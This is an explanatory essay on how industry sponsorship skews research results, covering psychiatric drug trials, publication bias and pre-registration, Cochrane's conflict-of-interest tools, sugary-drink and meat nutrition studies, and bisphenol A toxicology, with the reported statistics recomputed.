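Two drugs can't each be better than the other overall, so companies backing the best drugs does not explain this pattern. But each drug could be better than the other in some respect. Heres and colleagues give the example of a company whose drug causes little weight gain. The company can run a trial comparing its drug's effect on weight with that of a drug known to cause a lot of weight gain, and win fairly even if its drug treats schizophrenia no better.

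The team then read the full reports to see how the sponsor's drug might have gained an advantage. For risperidone, studies in the mid-1990s had suggested a best dose of 4 to 8 mg a day, with more movement problems and no extra benefit at higher doses. Janssen's own trials used 2 to 6 mg. Competitors consistently used more, in some trials up to 12 mg, and one trial excluded the 4 mg dose. Competitors often capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose.

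How fast doctors raise a dose can matter as much as the final dose. They have to increase risperidone and clozapine in steps, but can start patients on a full dose of olanzapine. In a trial of only a few weeks, a drug that has to be increased slowly may not have had time to work. This problem is hard to avoid entirely, since raising a dose too quickly causes more side effects.

Patients' earlier treatment can also bias the comparison. Risperidone had been on the market for more than five years when companies began to test several newer drugs against it. Some of the patients in those trials had probably already tried it without success, and the investigators rarely reported whether they had excluded such patients. Including them would make risperidone look worse than it is for someone who has never taken it.

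Investigators running a non-inferiority trial aim to show that a drug is not much worse than its rival, and they must decide beforehand how much worse is acceptable. Some set a lenient limit. In two trials of the antipsychotic ziprasidone, the drug would have counted as equivalent with just over 60% of the rival's effect.

Authors could still choose what to emphasise after the results came in. Some reports described the advantages of the sponsor's drug in detail and put its disadvantages in a short sentence at the end. In one olanzapine trial, olanzapine and the comparison drug did not differ on 21 of 25 measures of efficacy, but the abstract stressed olanzapine's greater efficacy. Companies also presented the same trial at several conferences with a different first author each time, which could make it look like several trials.

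Heres and colleagues cautioned that most of the flaws were subtle, and that only repeating a trial without its flaw could show whether the flaw had changed the result. They also noted that the two researchers who looked for flaws knew who the sponsors were, and looked only for flaws that would help the sponsors. A search for choices that hurt the sponsors might have found some too. The independent trials were not an ideal standard either, because they were small, with between 9 and 113 patients in each group. The team suggested that a company testing a rival's drug could ask the rival how to dose it.

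### The same drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom, an economist at Ohio State University, measured how much better a drug looks when its manufacturer is involved, whereas Heres and colleagues counted which drugs won. The data came from two large reviews that had tried to gather every double-blind trial, published or not, of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. The main analysis uses the 509 published trials, which had 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients who all get the same treatment). Oostrom counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's manufacturer or marketer had funded the trial, employed an author, released the data on its website, or appeared in the acknowledgements or statement of interests.

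Trials of the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac show how the method works. Wyeth introduced Effexor in 1993 and spent about the next 15 years comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in 1 of the 3 trials with other funding. All 17 trials were double-blind and compared the same two drugs on the same standard outcomes. But the second group has only three trials, so one more win for Effexor would have made it two out of three.

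To use all the trials at once, Oostrom estimated an equation of roughly this form:

efficacy = β × sponsored + baseline for this drug against this comparator + controls + error

"Sponsored" is 1 if the drug's manufacturer was involved and 0 otherwise. Each drug has a separate baseline for every drug or placebo it was tested against, so β reflects only differences between trials of the same pair. Oostrom also controlled for the period in which the trial appeared and the rating scale it used. Efficacy is the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half for antidepressants, and the average improvement in a symptom score for antipsychotics. Oostrom put both on a common scale and measured each drug's advantage over the placebo or, where there was none, over the least effective drug.

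The estimated effect of sponsorship, β, was 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05 and an interval from about 0.07 to 0.27. This is about half the average advantage of a drug over what it was tested against, which was 0.35 standard deviations across all arms. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in their trial, on a base of 39%, and 10 points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, on a base of 24%.

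Results for individual drug pairs can be misleading. Paroxetine beat a placebo by 16 percentage points when its manufacturer was involved and by only 2 points otherwise, but Oostrom's online appendix lists 29 sponsored paroxetine arms in that comparison and only one unsponsored arm. The overall direction is more reliable, since a drug did relatively better when sponsored in 31 of the 42 drug combinations with varying sponsorship.

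Oostrom also compared companies with one another, leaving out pairs that had any unsponsored trials. The effect was larger, at 0.25 standard deviations, as one would expect if each company's trials favour its own drug, because the two biases add up. Bias among independent researchers can't explain this result, since these pairs include no unsponsored trials.

The result for antipsychotics alone was weaker, at 0.09, and not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is surprising given the 27 out of 30 that Heres and colleagues found. The antipsychotic sample is small, so the difference may be due to chance. It may also be due to method, because Heres and colleagues rated what abstracts emphasised, whereas Oostrom took the same standard outcome from every trial. Some of the sponsors' wins may have come from choosing which outcomes to put in the abstract.

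A simple comparison that ignores which drugs the trials tested exaggerates the sponsorship effect, giving an estimate of 0.38, more than twice the estimate with controls for the drugs. Part of the excess arises because nobody sponsors a placebo, and part because companies test more effective drugs. Sponsors chose comparators that were weaker by about 0.13 standard deviations, but controlling for the comparator as well as the drug barely changed the estimate. In psychiatry, at least, weak comparators do not seem to be the main source of the effect.

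Oostrom roughly estimates that without the funding effect, about two fewer of the 30 drugs would have been approved and doctors would have written 8% to 18% fewer prescriptions. These estimates assume that approvals and prescriptions directly follow reported efficacy, and they would be too high if doctors already discount sponsored trials.

### What the comparison can't rule out

Sponsorship was not random, so the estimate is causal only if trials of the same pair of drugs were equally fair tests apart from who paid. But sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average, and a drug approved after some lucky early results will tend to do worse in later trials, whoever runs them. When Oostrom adjusted for the time since approval, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.14 but remained statistically significant.

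Counting large trials more heavily than small ones reduced the estimated effect further, to 0.10, as did leaving out everything before 1991. The effect does not disappear, but "half of a drug's advantage" is probably too high for large or recent trials.

The estimate also depends on older drugs. Governments and academics rarely test a drug that is still new, and for antidepressants that had no generic version, sponsorship did not vary within a pair. Depression and schizophrenia may also be unusual because doctors score the symptoms by judgement, which gives a sponsor more room to influence the result than a count of deaths would. The study measures only efficacy, so it does not fill the gap that the Cochrane review left on harms.

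### Unpublished trials and trial design

A sponsor's drug might do better because the company designed or ran its trials differently, or because it kept disappointing trials out of the journals. Lexchin and colleagues found that company-funded research was less likely to be published, but the studies they relied on had not checked whether the unpublished trials were the disappointing ones.

Oostrom's data included 77 unpublished trials, which made it possible to test whether a drug's efficacy affected publication. For sponsored drugs, each additional standard deviation of efficacy was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication. For unsponsored drugs, the difference was 3 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Most unsponsored trials with poor results were published, so journals were evidently willing to print such results.

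How much of the sponsorship effect unpublished trials explain depends on how many there are. When Oostrom added the 77 unpublished trials, the effect fell by about 20%. But most unpublished trials never become available. To estimate how many are missing, Oostrom checked 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them in the data. On that basis, the data might include only about one in four trials. If that ratio applies only to unpublished trials, so that each of the 77 represents four, the effect falls by about 50%. If it applies to all the trials in the data, and the missing ones resemble the 77, the effect falls by about 90%.

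Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the effect. That may be right, but only the first 20% comes from trials that anyone has seen. The 90% figure requires counting each unpublished trial 19 times, and Oostrom describes the calculation as back-of-the-envelope, with large standard errors. In addition, the four-to-one estimate comes from trials registered after 2005, while the average trial in the data appeared in 2001.

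There is no clear evidence that differences in trial design explain the sponsorship effect. Trials with different sponsors were similar in length, size, starting dose, dropout rate, and the sex and initial severity of their patients. After adjusting for these and for age, the effect was 0.16. Oostrom also predicted how well each drug should do given the characteristics of its trial. In that test, differences in design accounted for 4% of the sponsorship effect, with an interval from −38% to 45%, so design could still explain nearly half of it.

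Oostrom also did not measure several of the choices that worried Heres and colleagues, such as the maximum dose a trial allowed, how quickly the dose rose, and the inclusion of patients for whom the rival drug had already failed. Oostrom's finding counts against crude differences between trials, such as enrolling less severely ill patients, as an explanation, but it provides little evidence about those finer choices.

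### Pre-registration

If companies bury disappointing trials, an obvious remedy is pre-registration, which requires them to enter every trial in a public register before it starts. The entry usually lists the outcomes the investigators plan to measure, and it lets others notice if the results never appear. In 2003, Lexchin and colleagues called pre-registration the only way to prevent publication bias and noted that it had been proposed in 1986 but never put into practice.

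The members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, then refused to publish any trial that started after 1 July 2005 unless the investigators had registered it before enrolling patients. This forced companies to register any trial they wanted to use in their marketing, because they needed those journals to publish it.

Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations up to 2005 and about 0.07 afterwards, a statistically significant difference. The effect was close to zero among pre-registered trials, but the difference from unregistered trials was less certain because only 12% of the arms belonged to registered trials.

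This is encouraging, but registration may not explain all of the decline. A 2007 US law required companies to report results as well as register trials, and attitudes to transparency were changing at the same time. Some of the decline also seems to predate the registration rule, since leaving out trials from before 1991 already lowers the average effect to 0.10.

This result also fits poorly with the explanation based on missing trials. The 163 registered trials from 2006 to 2010 come from the period when the sponsorship effect was small, but more than three-quarters of them had no results in the data. If unpublished trials caused most of the effect, it should have stayed large. Perhaps companies became less selective about which trials they left unpublished, or perhaps registration helped in another way, by making it harder to switch outcomes after seeing the results, but Oostrom's data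 are not enough to tell.

### Should funding count as a risk of bias?

Researchers who combine trials in a systematic review must decide whether and how to account for sponsorship. Cochrane's reviewers rate each trial with a risk-of-bias tool that covers randomisation, blinding, missing data and selective reporting. In 2013 Lisa Bero and Jonathan Sterne disagreed about whether the tool should also include the source of funding.

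Bero argued that the tool should include funding because it is associated with a systematic difference in results, which is what a bias is. She said that the existing items do not capture this difference, and that the evidence for it is at least as good as for some things the tool already covers. Bero thought opponents were assuming that reviewers could identify every way a sponsor influences a trial and measure each one perfectly. The 2017 Cochrane review strengthened her case by finding that the gap remained when trials scored equally on the standard checks. Bero told Medical Xpress (2017) that "we have no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

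Sterne, a medical statistician, agreed that conflicts of interest were a huge problem and that Cochrane dealt with them badly. But he thought a funding item would misidentify the source of the problem. He argued that skilled professionals run most industry trials, and that there is little evidence that they use worse methods or commit fraud more often. In his view, the problem comes mainly from unreported outcomes, unreported trials and the choice of comparator.

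One of his examples was the flu drug Tamiflu. The published trials may have been sound, and he saw little sense in marking them down because other trials were missing. "It is the meta-analysis that is biased", he said, because it almost certainly omits the negative studies. He wanted reviewers to search registers and regulators' files for the missing trials, and to judge the risk from missing evidence for the whole body of trials. To deal with weak comparators, he proposed comparing all the available drugs in a single analysis. Every review would still report funding, as context and as a reason to search harder for missing trials.

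Oostrom's results mostly support Sterne's view of where the bias is. If the sponsorship effect comes largely from unpublished trials, a reviewer won't find it by examining the published ones. But Sterne's remedy depends on finding the missing trials, which is often impossible. When they can't be found, the sponsor's name is one of the few clues to how much may be missing, which is close to Bero's point. A funding item would be a crude way to use that clue, though. Companies pay for about 70% of trials, so the item would mark down most of the evidence without separating the distorted trials from the sound ones.

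Many reviewers counted sponsorship as a risk of bias without waiting for a decision. Cochrane's 2008 handbook had allowed this, according to *Reporting of conflicts of interest from drug trials in Cochrane reviews*. Cochrane later found that 28 of 100 of its reviews had included funding or conflicts of interest in their assessments. Sterne's milder proposal, that every review should show who paid for the trials, has not become normal practice either. *User experience of applying AMSTAR 2 to appraise systematic reviews*, a commentary on a checklist for judging reviews, notes that the vast majority of reviews do not report who funded the trials.

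Cochrane eventually kept funding out of its main risk-of-bias tool and developed a separate one. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the five domains in the current version of the main tool, none of which is funding. In 2015 Cochrane's methods group decided to develop the Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT), and the developers discussed a near-final version at a meeting in May 2025.

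In *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, Lundh, Boutron and colleagues describe a tool with which reviewers answer questions about a trial's funders and main academic researchers, then judge whether there is "notable concern" about the trial as a whole. Reviewers also record whether they had enough information to judge. The researchers suggest then analysing the trials with and without notable concern separately, or repeating the main analysis without those that raised it. This avoids treating every sponsored trial as biased and shows readers how much the result depends on the trials that raised concern.

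TACIT covers researchers' personal ties because these may matter as well as the trial's funding. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites a study of 190 trials in leading clinical journals in which results were more positive when the authors had declared conflicts of interest. Cochrane began training reviewers to use TACIT with a February 2026 webinar, *How to address conflicts of interests in systematic reviews using TACIT*. The developers released the tool before formal publication to collect feedback, and Cochrane's page on TACIT dates its submission to a journal to early 2026.

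## Nutrition studies paid for by drink and meat companies

Companies can sell food without running a trial first, so they often turn to research only after someone has linked a product to obesity or heart disease. By then, like the tobacco companies, they may need only a conclusion that the evidence is insufficient. The drink articles that Lesser and colleagues analysed in 2007 covered three kinds of drink and many health effects, so sponsored and independent articles could have reached different conclusions because they studied different subjects. Later researchers asked narrower questions, which makes that explanation less plausible for their results.

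### Sugary drinks and weight gain

Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, examined 17 systematic reviews of whether sugar-sweetened drinks cause weight gain. A systematic review uses stated rules to search for all the studies on a question. One review reached different conclusions for adults and for children, so there were 18 conclusions in total. Two researchers who did not know about the reviewers' funding or conflicts of interest separately classified each conclusion as either that the drinks may cause weight gain or that the evidence was insufficient or contradictory. They agreed on 93% of the conclusions. None of the reviews found a significant benefit from the drinks.

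Five of the six reviews with a disclosed financial tie to the food industry found the evidence insufficient. Only 2 of the other 12 conclusions were the same.

(5 ÷ 6) ÷ (2 ÷ 12) = 0.833 ÷ 0.167 = 5.0

The 95% confidence interval, 1.3 to 19.3, is very wide because the comparison includes so few reviews. If one of the six had reached the opposite conclusion, the relative risk would have been 4.0. If one more of the other 12 had found the evidence insufficient, it would have been 3.3. As with the mobile phone experiments, the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size is not. At the bottom of the interval, the effect would be about as large as in drug trials, and at the top it would be well above the 7.0 from the passive smoking reviews. We therefore can't tell from this study whether funding from drink companies distorts research more than funding from drug companies does.

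The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because the calculation treats the reviews as independent. Three of the six conflicted reviews shared authors, and so did two of the others.

Adjusting for publication year and journal standing hardly changed the result. The reviews differed in which studies they included. Two reviews without conflicts of interest and one funded by industry had not searched all the available literature, and another industry-funded review left out a randomised trial that an earlier review had included.

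Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not show which reviewers were right. They cite the two largest and best trials in children, which support the view that sugary drinks cause weight gain. But those trials appeared in 2012, after all six reviews with conflicts of interest. They are therefore better evidence that the drinks cause weight gain than that it was unreasonable to write "insufficient" in 2008.

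### Sixty experimental studies and a lawsuit

In 2015 San Francisco adopted a rule requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, and the drinks industry sued. The city asked Dean Schillinger, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, for a report on the science. According to MinnPost, Schillinger noticed while compiling it that industry-sponsored studies had different results from independent ones, which led to a more rigorous analysis.

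Schillinger, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Do Sugar-Sweetened Beverages Cause Obesity and Diabetes?*, searched for experimental studies published between 2001 and mid-2016. They left out observational studies and studies supported by the bottled water and dairy industries, which compete with soft drinks. Of the remaining 60 studies (28 trials and 32 reviews of trials), 34 found a link between the drinks and obesity or diabetes, and 26 did not.

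The article as first published reported that all 26 studies that found no link had industry ties, compared with 1 of the 34 that found one. Journalists spread those figures, including Seaman in *Industry-Funded Soda Studies Don't Recognize Obesity Risks*. The journal later corrected the first figure to 25 of 26. After the correction, 25 of the 26 studies with industry ties found no link, compared with 1 of the 34 without ties. The relative risk of finding no link is 32.7, with an interval from 4.7 to 225.8. As in the tobacco reviews, the estimate is unstable, here because only one independent study found no link. A second would have halved the estimate to about 16.

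Of the 28 trials, 8 found no link, compared with 18 of the 32 reviews, although the reviews were supposed to summarise trials. Some may have covered trials other than these 28. Still, reviewers have more room for judgement than researchers recording volunteers' weight in a trial, and most of the industry-tied studies in the sample were reviews.

The American Beverage Association, the industry's trade body, replied that Schillinger was biased because he was a paid expert for San Francisco in the lawsuit. He answered that he would not be an expert in the case if the association and others had not challenged the law: "I can thank them for being paid." The association also called the article an opinion piece meant to influence voters in several places that were about to vote on soda taxes. It said its own research met the highest standards of integrity.

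Schillinger's work for the city was a conflict of interest, but anyone can look up the 60 studies and repeat the count. A more serious weakness is that he tested the pattern on research that probably included the studies where he first noticed it. The published letter also does not describe any blinding of the people who classified the studies.

The lawsuit shows why the industry would pay for a finding of "no link". Schillinger recounts in *Sponsor Influence in Diabetes Research* that the industry argued the city could not compel a warning on "a subject of scientific controversy", and cited studies to show that there was one. The judge, Edward Chen, rejected this reasoning, writing that disagreement about the science does not automatically create a controversy, because science is almost always debatable at some level. Schillinger told Seaman that if the matter were truly controversial, some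 independent studies would also have found no link.

### Red meat and the choice of comparison

López-Moreno, Fresán and Marchena-Giráldez (2025), in *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest*, and their colleagues reviewed 44 clinical trials of unprocessed red meat and risk factors for heart disease. Two-thirds of the trials had a link to the red meat industry. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

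| | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-linked trials | 6 | 23 | 0 | 29 |
| Independent trials | 0 | 4 | 11 | 15 |

They report that industry-linked trials were nearly four times as likely to have a favourable or neutral outcome, and call the figure of 3.75 (interval 1.62 to 8.67) an odds ratio. It is the relative risk, because all 29 industry-linked trials had a favourable or neutral outcome, compared with 4 of the 15 others, and 29/29 divided by 4/15 is 3.75. The odds ratio would be infinite, because no industry-linked trial had an unfavourable outcome.

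Much of the gap between industry-linked and independent trials may come from what the volunteers ate instead of red meat. Of the 23 trials that compared red meat with other animal protein, 16 had a neutral outcome. Of the 10 that compared it with plant protein, 7 had an unfavourable one. No industry-linked trial had an unfavourable outcome, so all seven must have been independent. At most three of the ten plant comparisons were therefore industry-linked, although industry-linked trials made up 29 of the 44 overall. If both groups had chosen their comparators in the same way, one would expect six or seven of the ten to be industry-linked.

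This reverses the weak-comparator problem in drug research, where a company wants a comparator that its product can beat. For a beef producer, a finding of no difference is good enough, and testing beef against another meat can produce one. Such a trial doesn't show whether people should replace beef with beans. López-Moreno and colleagues conclude that these comparisons may underestimate the benefit of eating less red meat, though they rate the quality of the evidence as low or very low.

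*Beef Consumption and Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors* pooled randomised trials of beef and found no difference in results by source of funding. It also rated 71% of the trials funded by the beef industry as having a low risk of bias, against 40% of the others. The lack of a funding effect is hard to reconcile fully with the findings of López-Moreno and colleagues, but the methods differed. Pooling averages the changes that researchers measured, while López-Moreno and colleagues graded each trial's reported outcome, so two trials with similar numbers could get different grades. A comparison by funder can also easily miss a real difference when the number of trials is modest.

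### What "16 times" means

In *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026) collected a much broader sample of 500 articles on meat and health from 2014 to 2023, covering every kind of study from randomised trials to literature reviews. A study counted as industry-tied if it declared meat industry funding, an author employed by the industry or a relevant conflict of interest. One researcher classified the conclusions before learning of any industry ties, and a second checked a tenth of them.

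| | Favourable | Neutral or mixed | Unfavourable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ties | 54 | 21 | 3 | 78 |
| Unclear | 23 | 24 | 52 | 99 |
| No industry ties | 28 | 88 | 207 | 323 |

Teimouri and colleagues write that studies with industry ties were "16 times more likely" to reach favourable conclusions, and DeSmog's *Industry-Linked Studies Disproportionately Advocate Meat Consumption* repeated the phrase. This again treats an odds ratio as a relative risk. The relative risk is:

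(54 ÷ 78) ÷ (28 ÷ 323) = 0.692 ÷ 0.087 ≈ 8.0

The crude odds ratio is about 23. The odds ratio adjusted for study design and quality is 16.4 (interval 7.5 to 35.8), based on the 391 studies for which adjustment was possible. Eight times as likely is still a very large difference, and unlike the earlier figures, it does not depend on one or two studies.

But some of the 500 studies were about cancer and others about nutrition, and a conclusion that meat had "increased nutritional value" counted as favourable. The adjustment did not account for which health outcome a study examined. If the industry paid for studies of nutrients while universities studied cancer, a large gap would appear even if every study was right. Navid Teimouri, the lead researcher, similarly told DeSmog that meat helps undernourished people, so it is easy to design a study "where you can know ahead what type of result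 you'll get".

The sponsors were nearly always trade bodies, such as the US Beef Checkoff and Meat and Livestock Australia, and never individual meat companies. The Australian body funded nutrition research with the stated aim of "communicating an evidence-based narrative" about red meat's benefits. That aim gives a sponsor a strong reason to choose research questions likely to produce answers favourable to red meat.

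Only 33 of the 63 studies that declared meat industry funding also declared a conflict of interest. Of the 99 studies whose ties were unclear, 23% were favourable. That share falls between those of the other two groups, which suggests that some of the 99 had industry ties. If so, leaving them out of the main comparison probably did little harm. Undeclared ties among the 323 "independent" studies would matter more, and would mean the true gap is larger than the one measured.

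### White hat bias

All these comparisons use independent studies as the standard, but the drinks industry disputes that those studies deserve this status. Maia Jack, the American Beverage Association's chief science officer, wrote in a letter to the journal about Schillinger's article that "intellectually motivated biases are as important as financial conflicts of interest". Schillinger calls this equivalence dangerous.

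In a 2010 paper on obesity research, Mark Cope and David Allison coined the term "white hat bias" for the distortion of information in the service of what people see as righteous ends. Their evidence included 207 citations by other scientists of two papers that found no effect of sugary drinks on obesity. Most of the citations misleadingly described the findings in ways that made the drinks look worse. Publication bias against findings of no harm would add to the distortion and make honest industry studies look biased by comparison.

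Allison took funding from the food and drink industry and co-wrote two of the six conflicted reviews in Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues' sample. That is a reason to check the citation counts, but it does not make them wrong. Schillinger's figures also slightly support the idea. Researchers usually plan a trial to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting a real effect, so even if sugary drinks are harmful, two to four of every 20 trials should fail to detect the harm. Schillinger's sample contained about 20 trials without industry ties, and at most one of them found no link. The shortfall is small and could be due to luck or to measuring several outcomes in each trial, but it makes the near-unanimity among independent studies weaker evidence than Schillinger suggested.

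White hat bias can't be the whole explanation. It could lead independent studies to overstate harm, but it doesn't explain why 25 of 26 industry-tied studies found no link, unless there is none. For sugary drinks, large trials in children are evidence of a link. The evidence on meat is less settled because the results depend heavily on what the meat is compared with.

Marion Nestle, a nutrition professor at New York University, replies differently in *Industry-funding analysis of the week* (2025). She grants that ideology, including a preference for plant-based diets, affects research, but argues, as Lesser and colleagues did, that only money always biases it in the same direction. This argument is less convincing in nutrition than in other fields, because few public health researchers hope to find soft drinks harmless, so their biases may not cancel out.

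### Why the estimates differ so much

*Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) covers nutrition as a whole. Of 775 reports screened, 12 compared industry-sponsored nutrition studies with others, and eight of these, covering 340 studies, had conclusions data that could be pooled. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion, but the difference was not statistically significant because the confidence interval, 0.99 to 1.72, just includes 1.

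The estimate by Chartres and colleagues is almost the same as the 1.34 that the Cochrane review found for conclusions about drugs and devices, but less precise. The data fit anything from no effect to a 72% increase, so calling the result null can mislead. Chartres and colleagues write that their findings "suggest but do not establish" an association. Their search ended in October 2015, before the analyses by Schillinger, López-Moreno and Teimouri.

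Even so, 1.31 is far below 5, 8 or 33. Bero's own findings span much of that range. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Review of industry-sponsored nutrition studies* (2016) notes that a few months earlier she and other researchers had reported that industry-funded work on artificial sweeteners was 17 times more likely to have favourable results.

The table below compares the reviews by the share of studies that did not go against the product, so neutral and "insufficient evidence" conclusions count along with favourable ones. The first row comes from Katan (2007), *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, which covers only the intervention studies among the drink articles reviewed by Lesser and colleagues. The "other" studies in that row include some with mixed funding.

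| Review | Industry-tied | Other | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katan, drinks | 16 of 16 | 12 of 19 | 1.6 |
| Teimouri and colleagues, meat | 75 of 78 | 116 of 323 | 2.7 |
| López-Moreno and colleagues, red meat | 29 of 29 | 4 of 15 | 3.75 |
| Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues, sugary drinks | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 5.0 |
| Schillinger and colleagues, sugary drinks | 25 of 26 | 1 of 34 | 32.7 |

In every row, between 83% and 100% of the industry-tied studies had no bad result for the product. The relative risk varies twentyfold mainly because the results of the other studies differ. When most independent studies also have no bad result, the relative risk has to be small. In Katan's row it could not have been higher than 1.6, since none of the sponsored studies had a bad result. A pooled relative risk of 1.31 is therefore compatible with sponsors hardly ever getting a bad result, if the pool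 includes many foods that independent researchers also view favorably.

For the same reason, the data do not support DeSmog's remark that the impact of meat industry links "appears to far outstrip" that of other sectors. On this measure, the relative risk for meat is one of the lowest in the table, and counting only clearly favourable conclusions raises it to 8.0.

The measured funding effect also depends on how researchers define a good result. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded nutrition studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings than others, and grains accounted for most of the difference. But a positive finding helps a cereal maker and hurts a soft drink company, so combining their studies will hide part of any funding effect.

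Researchers who measure funding effects tend to pick products that are already in dispute. The large effects they report come from studies of sugary drinks and red meat, where independent research threatens sales, and would be a poor guide to funding effects in studies of less disputed foods such as oats.

It is not clear that better methods would close the gap. Five of the reports that Chartres and colleagues reviewed compared the quality of sponsored and other studies, and none found a difference. Chartres's doctoral thesis, *Reducing Bias in Public Health Guidelines* (2019), which includes further reviews on whole grains and dairy foods, found an association between sponsorship and outcomes even after accounting for the quality of each study's methods. Chartres attributes the same pattern in drug trials to the choice of question and selective publication. Sponsors can also shift attention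 to a different subject. Coca-Cola funded the Global Energy Balance Network, which, according to Boston University's *When industry and public health collide*, blamed obesity on inactivity instead of diet.

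## Chemical industry research on bisphenol A and glyphosate

Like a soft drink company, the maker of a chemical already on sale needs only a finding of "no harm". Much of the evidence on chemicals comes from experiments on laboratory animals, and the designer's choice of breed, doses and control groups can make harm almost impossible to detect. Critics say this happened with bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics. The main complaint about research on the weedkiller glyphosate is that the manufacturer's staff wrote papers for outside scientists to sign.

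### The dispute over low doses of bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard, clear polycarbonate plastic and the resins that line food cans. By 2003 factories could make more than six billion pounds of it a year. Small amounts leach into food and drink, and heat and wear speed this up. In 1936, long before anyone made bottles from BPA, the chemist Charles Dodds reported that it mimics the hormone oestrogen.

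Regulators set a safe limit for BPA without testing it at the doses people get from packaging. The standard method is to give animals large doses, find the lowest one that does harm and divide it by a safety factor. The lowest dose of BPA tested, 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, was harmful. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided this by 1,000 and treated 50 micrograms per kilogram a day as safe.

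In 1997 Frederick vom Saal, a biologist at the University of Missouri, and his colleagues reported that feeding pregnant mice 2 or 20 micrograms of bisphenol A (BPA) per kilogram a day enlarged the prostates of their male offspring. Toxicologists found this hard to accept because they normally assume that effects grow with the dose. But *The Toxic Origins of Disease* explains that hormones usually stimulate their receptors at low concentrations, while high concentrations can saturate the receptors and block the response. *Large effects from small exposures* (vom Saal and Welshons, 2006) describes an experiment on rat pituitary cells in which the response to BPA peaked at 230 parts per trillion and was about half as strong at ten times that concentration. If whole animals respond the same way, high-dose tests could miss harm at low doses, and regulators would have to rethink their limits for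 BPA and many other chemicals.

### The count by source of funding

Vom Saal and Claude Hughes published a count of the low-dose animal studies in 2005. In *Bisphenol A* (2006), vom Saal and Hughes explain that they were answering a report from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, which had called the evidence for low-dose effects "very weak". The American Plastics Council had paid for that report, and it covered only 19 studies. Vom Saal and Hughes found that none of 11 industry-funded studies had reported low-dose effects, compared with 94 of 104 government-funded ones. Vom Saal and Welshons then updated the count to July 2005:

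| | Effect | No effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry funding | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Government funding | 109 | 10 | 119 |

The relative risk of finding no effect is:

(11 ÷ 11) ÷ (10 ÷ 119) = 1 ÷ 0.084 ≈ 11.9

This is larger than the relative risk of 7.0 in the passive smoking reviews, and more surprising because these are experiments, not reviews.

The government column probably overstates how consistent the evidence is. A study counted as finding an effect if any of its measurements changed significantly at any low dose, and many studies took several measurements at several doses. One mouse experiment on the list tested seven doses and found a change in the cells lining the uterus at 5,000 and 75,000 micrograms, but not at 50,000. That could be a real hormonal pattern or chance. University researchers may also have left some null results unpublished. Vom Saal also had a stake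 in the result, because he was counting studies for and against his own discovery.

The zero in the industry row may also be slightly off. Vom Saal and Welshons list a 2000 rat study by Elswick and colleagues among those that reported effects, with significant differences in prostate weight at three of five doses. Elsewhere in the article, they say that an industry hoping for a negative result funded the study. Perhaps they classified industry studies by their stated conclusions rather than their data. Reclassifying one study would barely change the gap, though, and none of these weaknesses comes close to explaining it.

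### Insensitive rats and missing controls

The ten government-funded studies that found no effects offer a clue to the cause. According to vom Saal and Welshons, most of them either looked for effects in the uterus that BPA does not produce, or used the CD Sprague-Dawley rat, a breed that responds weakly to any oestrogen. In one study, these rats did not respond at the doses given even to ethinylestradiol, the potent oestrogen in many contraceptive pills. A large industry-funded study directed by Rochelle Tyl and published in 2002 used the same breed.

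An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program reviewed the low-dose evidence and advised researchers to choose animals that respond to the type of chemical under study, not for "convenience and familiarity". A contract laboratory could easily have picked the CD rat, a standard laboratory animal, out of habit rather than to favor a sponsor. But if the breed produces null results regardless of who funds the study, a sponsor can get a null result without asking anyone to alter data. Choosing a weak comparator in a drug trial works similarly.

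The other complaint concerns positive controls. A positive control is a group of animals that receives something already known to cause the effect being studied. For BPA, researchers often use diethylstilbestrol (DES), a powerful synthetic oestrogen. If DES changes the animals and BPA does not, the experiment is good evidence that BPA is inactive at that dose. If neither changes them, the experiment may be unable to detect oestrogens. Without a positive control, researchers can't tell whether BPA was inactive or the experiment couldn't detect its effect.

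Tyl's 2002 study had no positive control, and in two other industry experiments the positive control failed. In October 1998 the Society of the Plastics Industry, a trade body, presented the design of two mouse studies meant to repeat vom Saal's work, and its handout listed a "Positive Control Group" on DES. Neither BPA nor DES affected the prostate in either study. In their 1999 articles, Ashby, Cagen and their colleagues did not clearly identify DES as the positive control, and they concluded that BPA had no effect. For such cases, the toxicology panel advised considering whether to declare the study inadequate and repeat it. Instead, George Pauli, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a newsletter that it was "troubling" that people acting in good faith had been unable to replicate vom Saal's findings.

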